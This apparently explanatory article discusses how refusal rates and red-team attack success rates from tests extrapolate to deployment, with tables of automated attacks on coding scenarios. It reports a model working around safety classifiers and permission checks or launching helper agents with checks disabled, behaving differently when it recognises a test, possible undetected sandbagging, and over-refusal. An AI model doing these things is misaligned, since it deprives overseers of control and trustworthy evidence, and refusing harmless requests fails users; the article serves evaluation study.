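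For the newest release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards, so a refusal rate measured under one name may not apply to the other.

### From a test to a million requests

A developer can forecast the number of refusals in deployment by multiplying the test refusal rate by the number of requests similar to the test prompts. Suppose claude.ai receives a million requests a day and 1% of them resemble the benign test prompts, which all concern sensitive topics. At a rate of 0.34%, Fable 5.1 would refuse 34 of those 10,000 requests. Applying the rate to all million requests would give 3,400 refusals, which is probably far too high because most requests don't concern sensitive topics.

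An average rate is enough to predict the total number of failures, but not how many different scenarios will produce one. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The last column shows in how many scenarios the attacker would have succeeded at least once if all had been equally vulnerable.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Expected if equally vulnerable |
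|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.15% | 4 of 40 | 10 |

In every row, the attacker broke fewer scenarios than expected if all scenarios were equally vulnerable, and all the successes against Sonnet 5 came from a small minority of scenarios. With one attempt per scenario, the attacker would have had about an 89% chance of finding no weakness in Sonnet 5 with thinking.

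The scenarios in which no attack succeeded may still fail with more attempts. After 200 unsuccessful attempts, a scenario could still have an attack success rate of up to 1.5%. At a rate of 0.1%, there is an 82% chance that all 200 attempts fail, but at least one of 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Forecasting beyond the number of samples taken therefore requires an assumption about how many scenarios have such low rates. The same applies to rare refusals, although ordinary users don't look for refusals the way attackers look for successful attacks.

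Real use produces enough data to observe rare events directly. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with the checks disabled. A test with 300 independent samples would have a 3% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs 0.01% of the time.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test, and let this influence a choice, more often than three earlier models did. Cheema objects that the company hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour. Real requests are less likely to look like tests, so comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in deployment could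 help to estimate the effect.

### What deployment records leave out

Deployment records have their own biases. Anthropic's monitoring covered internal use, and its employees probably ask for different things than the public does. Only vetted organisations get direct access to Mythos, while everyone else uses Fable. People also learn what a model refuses and stop asking for it, so a falling refusal rate may reflect a change in users' requests rather than in the model.

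Anthropic's finding of no sandbagging is weak evidence that none occurred, because a monitor can count only what it detects. Over-refusal is also hard to measure, because someone has to judge whether each refused request was harmless. Conversations are private, so outsiders usually can't check these judgements.

Most requests also appear in the records only once, so the records can't show whether a model refuses consistently. Some users retry, but mostly after a refusal, so their retries overstate how often the model changes its answer.

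A developer could combine the two approaches by drawing a random sample of logged requests and sending each to the model several times. This would preserve the real mix of topics and wordings and measure prediction noise. It would work best for short conversations whose users have agreed to this use of their data. For an agent, the developer would also have to recreate the files, websites and tool results from the original run. Anthropic's election test partly follows this approach, since its 600 prompts follow patterns from real use.
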